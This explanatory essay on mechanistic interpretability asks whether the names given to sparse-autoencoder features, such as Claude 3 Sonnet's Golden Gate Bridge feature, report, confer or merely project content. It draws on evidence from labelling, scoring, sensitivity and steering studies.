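# Do human labels for learned features in language models give them content, report it, or project it?

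## What is a feature, and what are the rival claims about its label?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and turns those numbers back into text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what the numbers in between do. In one of its main methods, researchers break a model's internal state into many small components, called features, and give each a short name in ordinary language, such as "transit infrastructure", "brain sciences" or "code error". They check a name against the text that activates the feature, and they strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's output changes.

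The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an auxiliary network on the model's internal states. They found a component, at position 31,164,353 on that network's list, whose strongest responses were almost all to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they named it after the bridge. When they forced the component to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The auxiliary network supplied only the component's position number and numerical behaviour, and its interpreters later added the words "Golden Gate Bridge". In doing so, they might have given the component a meaning, reported one it already had, or merely described it in their own terms.

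### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates before the model predicts the next token. The list at one point in this process is called an activation. Anthropic has not published the length of this list for Claude 3 Sonnet, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts it at over 10,000 numbers per token.

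Two numbers define an arrow from the corner of a sheet of paper to a point on it. An activation is the same kind of arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proportions among its numbers determine its direction, so (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) point the same way and differ only in length.

Each number in the list rarely tracks just one thing, so a researcher usually can't read the list entry by entry. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation, which is that the model encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles to each other. This arrangement, known as superposition, leaves individual neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. It also causes interference, since switching on one direction slightly switches on its neighbours.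 Templeton and colleagues motivate the method with two hypotheses, superposition and the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. A dictionary of well-named features is some evidence for these hypotheses, but the training procedure would return a list of directions even if they were false.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

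The auxiliary network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is trained to reproduce an activation after passing it through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active. Each unit of that layer is a feature, and the whole collection is a dictionary.

The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the activation and w_i is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot product w_i · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w_i. The number b_i is a learned offset. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens.

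The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that are left:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Each feature has its own learned direction d_i. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant b_dec. On this account, the feature named after the bridge is one such direction together with the rule for computing its strength.

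Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Each strength is multiplied by ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without changing the reconstruction.

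Without the penalty, a middle layer wider than the activation could reproduce its input perfectly and learn nothing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the network would copy the activation's coordinates into the layer's first few thousand positions and leave the rest at zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may not capture up to about a third of it. Many features were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens: roughly 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Of the 34 million features in the largest SAE,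 which include the bridge feature, only about 12 million fired in that sample.

None of the three formulas contains a word or a concept. Training compares lists of numbers, and labels are added only afterward. Because there are millions of features to describe, a second language model usually writes each label from samples of text on which the feature fired, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes.

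### A small example of what the penalty does

If we ignore the offsets, two different dictionaries can rebuild the two-number activation (3, 4) with zero error. One contains the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rebuilds it as 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1), so the strengths add up to 7. The other contains the oblique direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, and rebuilds it as 5·(0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5. Since the penalty is λ times the total strength, the second dictionary has the lower loss for every positive λ.

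The reason is that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than its two legs combined. A single oblique feature is penalized for the straight line from the origin to the activation, which is 5 long, while two features at right angles are penalized for both legs, 3 + 4 = 7. In both cases, the penalty also makes the SAE's output smaller than the activation. With λ = 1 and the oblique feature at strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 4.5, so the SAE returns (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4).

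Whether training produces the oblique feature depends on the data and the size of the dictionary. The oblique direction is nearly useless for the activation (3, 0), since the closest it can come is (1.08, 1.44). A dictionary with room for only two directions may do better with the axes, which together can reconstruct any pair of positive numbers. If it has room for a third direction and the data contain enough activations like (3, 4), it can add the oblique one and represent each of those activations with one feature instead of two.

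Suppose the first axis had tracked the colour blue and the second the shape square. The oblique feature then fires on blue squares. Grindrod uses this case to show why larger SAEs learn narrower features. A small SAE might learn circle, square, red, blue and green, while a larger one has room for all six combinations, so it can fire one feature where the small one would fire two. An interpreter who labels the oblique feature "blue square" correctly describes what activates it. But the model may still have been handling colour and shape separately, and the single feature may result from the SAE's penalty for using two.

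### Vehicle, content and reference

The word "feature" is used in two senses, which causes confusion. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes passages from two influential interpretability papers in which a feature is sometimes something inside the network, which weights connect to other features, and sometimes something in the world that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. On a street map, the printed blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content, and either can change without the other.

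Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend that interpretability researchers distinguish vehicles from content, and list the Golden Gate Bridge among the things "feature" denotes in the content sense. An SAE feature is a direction with a strength, so it is at most a vehicle. The bridge itself would be the content, if the feature has any.

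Content is also different from reference, the relation between a representation and the thing it picks out. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, contrasts the name "Saul Kripke", which refers to a philosopher, with "Zeus", which refers to no one but still purports to be about someone, unlike a meaningless noise. Speaks also repeats an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same creatures but mean different things. Similarly, two candidate labels for a feature may apply to exactly the same passages in every text anyone has tried and still ascribe different contents.

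### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. Franz Brentano, who revived the term in the nineteenth century, held that all and only mental phenomena have it. Speaks stresses that this is a substantive claim about minds, not part of the definition of intentionality, since words, maps and fuel gauges are about things too. So whether a state of a language model could be about a bridge remains an open question, even for someone who thinks machines have no minds.

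Defenders of Brentano usually say that maps and gauges have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about something only because some other agent uses or interprets them that way. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which are about Napoleon because they are a sentence in a language used by people who have beliefs about him. A state has original intentionality if its aboutness does not depend on an outside interpreter. The standard example is a belief. A woman's belief that it is raining seems to be about the weather whether or not anyone else interprets it.

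Computers are usually thought to have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a computer that is loaded with an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. A naive user might feel that another person was on the line, but on the traditional view the machine is still a tool, and its meaning is a by-product of how people use it. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but say it is not really an argument. Dennett goes on to deny that even human beings have original intentionality. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) rejects that conclusion for the contents of thoughts.

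### Three views of the label

A hiker finds lines on a rock face that match the paths in the valley below and says, "This is a map." If villagers cut the lines long ago to guide travellers, she has reported a fact about the rock. If the weather made the lines, but she and her friends begin to find their way by them, they have turned the rock into a map. If the weather made the lines and she simply sees a valley in them, as people see faces in clouds, we learn mostly about her from the remark.

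On the discovery view, the bridge label is the first kind of remark, because a correct label reports content that the feature already had. Much technical writing takes this for granted. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, for instance, says that each position in the list of SAE features generally "means something", and cites the bridge feature as an example. Chalmers writes more cautiously that the evidence leads researchers to hypothesise that the direction corresponds to a concept of the bridge. The discovery view does not require features to have original intentionality. The villagers' map has only derived content, and the hiker still discovers that content. Similarly, a feature's content might come from the people who wrote the model's training text, as long as none of it comes from the labeller.

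On the conferral view, people give a feature its content by labelling it or by using it under a label. In the bolder version, naming the feature is enough. In the milder version, people must also rely on the name, for example by building a monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the feature they call "deception" fires.

The projection view holds that the label expresses the interpreter's concepts and does not show that the model has such content. Its defender can agree that the bridge feature fires on text about the bridge, just as the cracks in the rock match the paths, but she denies that this match makes the feature about anything. A more modest defender allows that the feature has some content, perhaps content that English has no word for, and denies only that the label captures it. The interpreter need not be human. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable that Claude's own reading of the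 input determines how researchers interpret Claude's features.

The three views differ on what would follow if someone renamed the bridge feature "Alcatraz", after the island prison in the same bay, or if every interpreter vanished while the model kept running.

| View | The label changes to "Alcatraz" | The interpreters disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Conferral | The content changes too, at once if naming is enough, or once people rely on the new name | No feature gains content any more; features that nobody ever named or used never had any |
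| Discovery | The content stays and the new label is false | The content stays, since the labellers never supplied it |
| Projection | Only the description changes, to one that summarises the feature's behaviour less well | The descriptions go and the model loses nothing |

Conferral theorists can disagree about whether the content interpreters have given something lasts once nobody can interpret it. Some will say that a map nobody can read is still a map, others that it is just marked paper again. A vending machine example from Dennett and Haugeland illustrates relabelling on the milder version of the view. The machine's coin detector accepts American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where a local coin from the same American mints passes the same test. Nothing inside the machine changes, but an American quarter in the slot now counts as a slug.

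Changing a feature's label changes no weight in the network. If the bridge feature is renamed "Alcatraz", it keeps the same direction and the same strength on every token, and the model's next word is the same unless somebody acts on the new name. All three views predict this, so measuring outputs after relabelling could not decide between them. They differ over what counts as a mistake. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on some other bridges, which is a small misrepresentation if the feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge but no error if it is about famous landmarks. On the conferral view, the labellers or users set the standard for error. On the discovery view, the standard is to be found in the model and its history. On the projection view, there is no standard, or at least none that the label reveals.

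### Three questions inside "represents"

Chalmers quotes Anthropic's announcement of its results: "We have identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet". The word "represented" combines claims that can be true or false independently.

One claim is that a feature is a real unit, a component that the model itself works with. Reconstructing the model's activations well from features does not establish this. Grindrod asks readers to imagine every English word printed on its own sheet of paper, with each sheet cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be duplicates, and combining them can rebuild many different words. But what the shared strips have in common comes from the fonts and the cutting, and reveals nothing about what the words mean. He grants that SAE features have an advantage over the strips, because people can often interpret them. Williams and colleagues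 question the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and a division of the network that helps engineers control its output may not be the best one for detecting deception. On their standard, a unit is real enough if it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This standard is easier to meet than uniqueness, and overlapping dictionaries can all meet it.

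A further claim is that the unit has content, meaning that it is about something. A spark plug is as real a part of a car as the fuel gauge, and it has a larger effect on how the car runs, but only the gauge is about anything. Chalmers questions whether another feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "sycophancy", represents sycophancy. The feature is active when the model flatters the user, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. If the model is like that, the label correctly describes a disposition of the model, but the feature does not represent sycophancy. This reading fits the bridge feature less well, because no plausible disposition of a text predictor amounts to being a bridge. The bridge feature could still help produce certain words without representing anything.

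The last claim is that the feature's content is the one its label gives. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Similarly, the bridge feature might instead represent the name "Golden Gate Bridge", the sights of San Francisco, or text in the style of a travel guide. Templeton and colleagues allow, in discussing the feature's weaker responses, that their interpretations may "slightly misrepresent the feature's actual function". Testing can establish how far the evidence excludes these rivals, but what would make one of them correct is a separate question. Chalmers illustrates the distinction with the plus sign. Saying that "+" means addition is different from saying that it does so because of how a community uses it. He finds two main kinds of answer in the philosophical literature to what gives internal states their content. One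 appeals to information, meaning what the state reliably correlates with, and the other to use, meaning what further processing and behaviour the state drives.

Templeton and colleagues use two tests that correspond closely to these answers. The first tests for information, by checking whether the concept is present in the text when the feature is active. The second tests for use, by checking whether changing the feature's strength changes the output in a relevant way. A feature that passes both has the kind of evidence that most theories of content require, though the theories differ on which correlations and effects count, and on whether correlations and effects together are enough.

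The discovery view requires all three claims to be true before anyone writes a label. The other two views require less. Projection is compatible with a real unit, and conferral hardly needs one, because people can attach a meaning to almost anything stable enough to point at. Sailors steered by constellations, for example, though the stars in them only look grouped from Earth. If the bridge feature is a grouping of that sort, it could still become a useful sign for the people who watch it, and the model might still represent the bridge by some other vehicle. But the label would not be reporting what the feature already meant.

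## How does a feature get its label, and how well does the label fit?

To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where the feature fires. They then ask a person or, more often, a second language model called the explainer to read some of those passages and write a short description. They score the description by checking how well a reader who has only the description can predict where the feature fires. Apart from steering, nearly all the evidence that a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is correct comes from some version of this procedure.

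### Writing the label

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of automated labeling. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, measured the feature's strength on every token, and rescaled the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10. To get a label, they gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, only five of the 20 fragments with the highest strengths and asked it to suggest when the feature fires.

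Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline and gave the explainer more evidence. They recorded where features fired across 10 million tokens. For each feature, they showed the explainer, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens. Markers surrounded the tokens on which the feature fired, and a list after each passage gave the strength of each firing. They put the cost at $200 per million features. One feature fired on phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The explainer gets no information about the feature's direction, the other features in the dictionary, or what the model does with the feature.

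The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly were short and specific but fitted weaker activations badly. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths covered more cases, but some were too broad to be informative. The feature is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants the label to report its content has to decide which passages show that content best, and the passages alone don't determine that choice.

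This difficulty is older than SAEs. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, draws the lesson that explanations depend on the data searched for the strongest activations. If a neuron responds to lists of proper names, its strongest examples would be team line-ups in sports reports and the parties to lawsuits in court records. An interpreter who had only the sports reports would label the neuron "football teams" and have no reason to doubt it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that the concepts in a body of text limit the descriptions anyone can draw from it.

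### Scoring the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the first widely used score, simulation scoring. They worked on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and later researchers applied the method to SAE features. A simulator model reads the label and a passage and guesses the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real strengths:

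r = Σ (a_t − ā)(g_t − ḡ) / √[ Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (g_t − ḡ)² ]

Here a_t is the real strength on token t, g_t is the guess, and ā and ḡ are their averages. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the real strengths, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a five-token passage has real strengths 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Guesses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 score 1, because correlation ignores scale. Guesses of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, which wrongly include the fourth token, score about 0.61.

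The first results were poor. Feldhus and Kopf note that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. Part of the appeal of SAEs is that their features do better. Templeton and colleagues had the larger Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, then use the labels to predict how strongly each would activate on new text. The predictions were significantly better on average for the features.

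Most features fire so rarely that a small random sample of text contains no examples. Researchers therefore often compute the simulation score on a mix of passages where the feature fires most strongly and random passages. The 2023 protocol used 640 tokens per feature. Scoring this way saves money but leaves the feature's weaker firings almost untested.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should instead work as a classifier, separating text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't. In their detection scoring, a judge model is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. They used 100 passages of each kind per feature, drawing the firing passages equally from each tenth of the range of firing strengths. In a related test, fuzzing, the judge is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens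 on which the feature fires. Both tests cost at least five times less than simulation. Human ratings of 81 labels gave some support to the new scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

A judge can also score well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The site had cut most of the firing passages so that the strongest token came in the middle, ninth of 17. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages accepted and the share of non-firing passages rejected, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels and 0.5 for pure guessing.

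Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. When the marks on the non-firing passages were placed at random instead, the rule still scored 0.880, but it beat the language models in only about half of the runs. There is also no evidence that the judges used the shortcut. They rarely followed the middle token when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per judge. Still, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that never reads the label can score higher.

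Chen also ran a cleaner test, on ordinary passages cut at random points. A commercial model, Jev, guessed the strengths of 49 features from their correct labels, and its guesses correlated at 0.331 with the actual strengths. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, the correlation fell to 0.013. This is good evidence that labels carry information about when features fire, although the fit is far from perfect.

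### The bridge feature on a four-point rubric

To test the bridge label, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 places in the SAE's training data where the feature had fired and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fit each one, from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the label had nothing to do with the passage, a 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to a distant part, a 2 that it was loosely related to the text where the feature fired, and a 3 that it cleanly identified that text. They also checked some of the ratings by hand.

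When the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly, Claude 3 Opus rated all the text highly consistent with the label. The fit got worse as the firing weakened, and the weaker cases included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others because their labels were straightforward, and they do not present it as typical of the dictionary.

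They offer several explanations for the weak firings. Firing strength might represent the model's confidence, so that a weak firing is a guess that the bridge is present. The feature might respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The SAE might have separated neighbouring features badly, or interference from those features might activate this one slightly. The ratings are the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanations differ on whether a weak firing at another bridge is a mistake. It is a tentative error if strength represents confidence, and no error if strength represents closeness to a central example.

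A critic of the paper by Templeton and colleagues objected that the label describes only the feature's strongest firings, which are rare. The published plots show how well the label fits at each level of strength, and on the critic's reading, the text at the median firing is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge by the paper's own rubric. Templeton and colleagues had already given the main reply, that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They add that rounding weak firings down to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

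An invented example shows how both sides can be right about the same feature. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and its label is correct for all of the 50 strongest firings but only a tenth of the other 950. The label then fits 145 tokens, or 14.5%. If each of the top 50 firings has strength 10 and each of the rest has strength 0.5, the label fits 56% of the total strength (547.5 of 975). If we weight each firing by the square of its strength, which is roughly what it contributes to the SAE's reconstruction when reconstruction error is a squared distance, the label fits 96%.

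| How firings count | Share that the label fits (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Equally | 14.5% |
| In proportion to strength | 56% |
| In proportion to the square of strength | 96% |

The right measure depends on how the label is used. Someone who builds an alarm that sounds whenever the feature fires should expect 855 false alarms for every 145 correct ones, unless she sets a minimum strength. Someone who wants to know where the feature makes its largest contributions can mostly ignore the weak firings. The reply doesn't settle the question of content, because weak firings might add up, or affect the output in combination with other features, and then the label would leave out much of what the feature does. The rubric only compares weak firings with the label, so researchers would have to test how those firings affect the output.

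### Does the feature fire whenever the label applies?

The rubric test starts from text where the feature fired, so it cannot find passages about the bridge where the feature did not fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the stricter standard that a neuron should fire on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept in its label. The rubric tests the "only" part of this standard. Templeton and colleagues say they found the "all" part, called sensitivity, hard to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, with the English parentheticals removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language.

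Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity on a large scale. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature had fired and asked it to write ten new ones with the same property. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left labels out of the prompt so that a bad label could not lower a feature's score. When they added automatically generated labels, features fired on fewer of the new passages, apparently because some labels were too general.

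Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model. Of the 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. About 6% of the well-labelled features were therefore unreliable by this measure. But they had already dropped four in five of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. They acknowledge that this may favour simple features. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature such as "algebra" fires in place of the broader "math".

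The misses do not seem to come from badly written test passages. Human raters looked at 62 new passages on which a feature had failed to fire, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the feature had fired.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features still match their labels when the same content appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one to the other without losing anything, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in their letters. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B, a larger open-weight Google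 model.

Karne measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. In the lower-middle layers, the paraphrase overlap reached 0.57. Many features evidently respond to something that stays the same when the wording, language and alphabet all change.

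Individual features fit their labels less well. Karne selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia label named a topic or meaning. If a label such as "diseases and conditions" is correct without qualification, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases where it did not.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
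|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

By layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin letters. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the four versions but missed the Serbian Cyrillic one. A user could not tell this from the label. Two different explainer models gave similar results, so one bad labeller does not explain the problem. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in training, which fits the order of the columns, but did not test this directly.

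The design somewhat exaggerates the gap between languages. Karne chose features because they fired on the English and Russian sentences, which favors other English and Russian versions over Serbian ones. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem and is the stronger result. Karne also checked features only at the last token of each sentence, and notes that a more general feature might have fired in place of the missing one. In that case the model could still have represented the content another way.

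On the discovery view, the feature in the skier case might be about Olympic athletes and fail to detect them in Serbian Cyrillic, or it might be about something narrower than its label suggests. In the first case the feature has made an error by its own standard, and in the second the labeller has made one. The record of when the feature fires fits both possibilities equally well, so to choose between them we would need some account, apart from the label and that record, of what fixes the feature's content.

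### One label, many features

A label can fit a feature well and still fail to distinguish it from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features in 18 layers.

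McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaged over all the features, this remainder is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for nearly a third of it, since 101 features share that label and (101/722) × log₂ 101 is about 0.93.

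Some of this is harmless, since two features can have the same content. A model might well track plural nouns in each of its many layers, and the label could be true every time. But the experts' notes suggest that the features were not interchangeable. The notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as firing in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". So the short label often left out differences that the labeller had seen.

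The size of the effect in ordinary dictionaries is uncertain. The collection has many features for grammatical number, including 25 labelled "promotes singular verbs", so shared labels are probably more common in it than in a random sample. The two models' features also add up to 747, not the reported total of 722, and the one duplicate McCann mentions does not explain the difference. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but did not test any.

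Detection scoring cannot reveal the overlap, because two features that have the same label and fire on the same test passages must get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. McCann proposes, but does not run, a test that would penalise shared labels. A judge would read one feature's label and two passages, one on which only that feature fires and one on which only a similar feature fires, and try to pick the passage that matches the label. If the label were equally true of both features, the judge would be right about half the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test that includes, for each feature, up to 50 passages on which that feature does not fire but another with a similar direction does.

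### What a high score establishes

All of these scores compare a description with a pattern of firing. We can trust a label more if it also scores better than rules that ignore it, covers weak firings, holds up on new texts and separates the feature from its neighbours. A label that does all this correlates with the pattern, at least on text like that in the tests, and the correlation is unlikely to be a fluke. The correlation is a real finding because the model and the SAE fixed the pattern before anyone wrote the label. A projection theorist would therefore be wrong to claim that interpreters could have attached any name they liked.

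But labels that differ in meaning, like Quine's "has a heart" and "has kidneys", can get the same score. A description can also predict when something happens without giving its content. Many crickets chirp faster on warm nights, so "warm night" would score well as a label for fast chirping, whether the chirps were about the weather or the heat just sped up the crickets' muscles.

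## What does steering a feature show about its content?

A label can predict when a feature fires even if later layers of the model don't use the feature. To find out whether they do, researchers steer the feature, which means changing its strength while the model runs, and observe what the model writes.

### What clamping does to an activation

The most common form of steering is clamping, which holds a feature at a chosen strength c whatever the text is about. Templeton and colleagues split each activation x into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They recompute the reconstruction with c in place of the feature's own strength f_i(x), add the remainder back, and let the later layers run on the result. Only one term has changed, so the new activation is

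x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) · d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction. They make this change at every token.

In the earlier two-number example, the activation was (3, 4) and the oblique feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8), had a strength of 4.5. Suppose that 4.5 is the highest strength anyone has observed for this feature and we clamp the feature to ten times that, or 45. This adds 40.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (24.3, 32.4) to the activation, which becomes (27.3, 36.4). Its length grows from 5 to 45.5. In a real model, the other active features keep their strengths, but they are small compared with a feature clamped this high.

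If the feature does not fire on a piece of text, f_i(x) is zero and clamping adds c · d_i. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, plays no part in this. Interpreters base the label on when the encoder produces a positive strength, while steering tests how later layers respond to the decoder's direction. Training connects the encoder and decoder only by optimizing them for good reconstructions, which does not guarantee that later layers respond to the direction as the label would suggest.

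### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they clamped its feature for the bridge to ten times its maximum activation. The same week, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with this feature amplified, under the name Golden Gate Claude. It brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to pretend nor retrained it.

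Clamping the feature was a real test of its label, because the interpreters had written the label only from text on which the feature fires, and the clamp had the predicted effect on prompts where the feature is normally inactive. Clamping another feature, labelled "transit infrastructure", to five times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge in a reply that otherwise would not have included one.

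But the researchers could also choose the strength. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually require strengths outside the range observed in the SAE's training data, and that the strength needed varies by feature. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum of that range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. When researchers try several strengths and show the one at which the output matches the label, the match is weaker evidence than it would be at a strength fixed in advance.

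### From bridge talk to the bridge

It is tempting to conclude from the demonstration that the feature refers to the bridge. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. Clamping the feature makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. The clamp has this effect because the model ordinarily uses the feature when it talks about the bridge.
3. A feature that the model ordinarily uses in this way represents the bridge, and doesn't just make certain words more likely.
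4. A feature that represents the bridge refers to it.
5. So the feature refers to the bridge.

The demonstration establishes the claim about bridge talk. Templeton and colleagues also argue for the claim about ordinary use, calling their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. The claims about representation and reference need further argument.

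### Do features do what their labels predict?

The success with the bridge feature doesn't automatically extend to other labelled components. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported an early failure with neurons in GPT-2 XL rather than SAE features. It examined 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. Even at predicting when the neurons fired, these labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

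The researchers then tested whether neurons with a given kind of label carry the labelled information. In their illustration, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but a neuron is set to the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They built similar tasks around numbers, verbs, times and places, and swapped the values of increasingly large shares of the neurons in a layer. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words changed the answers far more often. So the method could detect causal effects, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons had them. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer, which may reflect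 the limits of neurons as units more than a problem with the labels.

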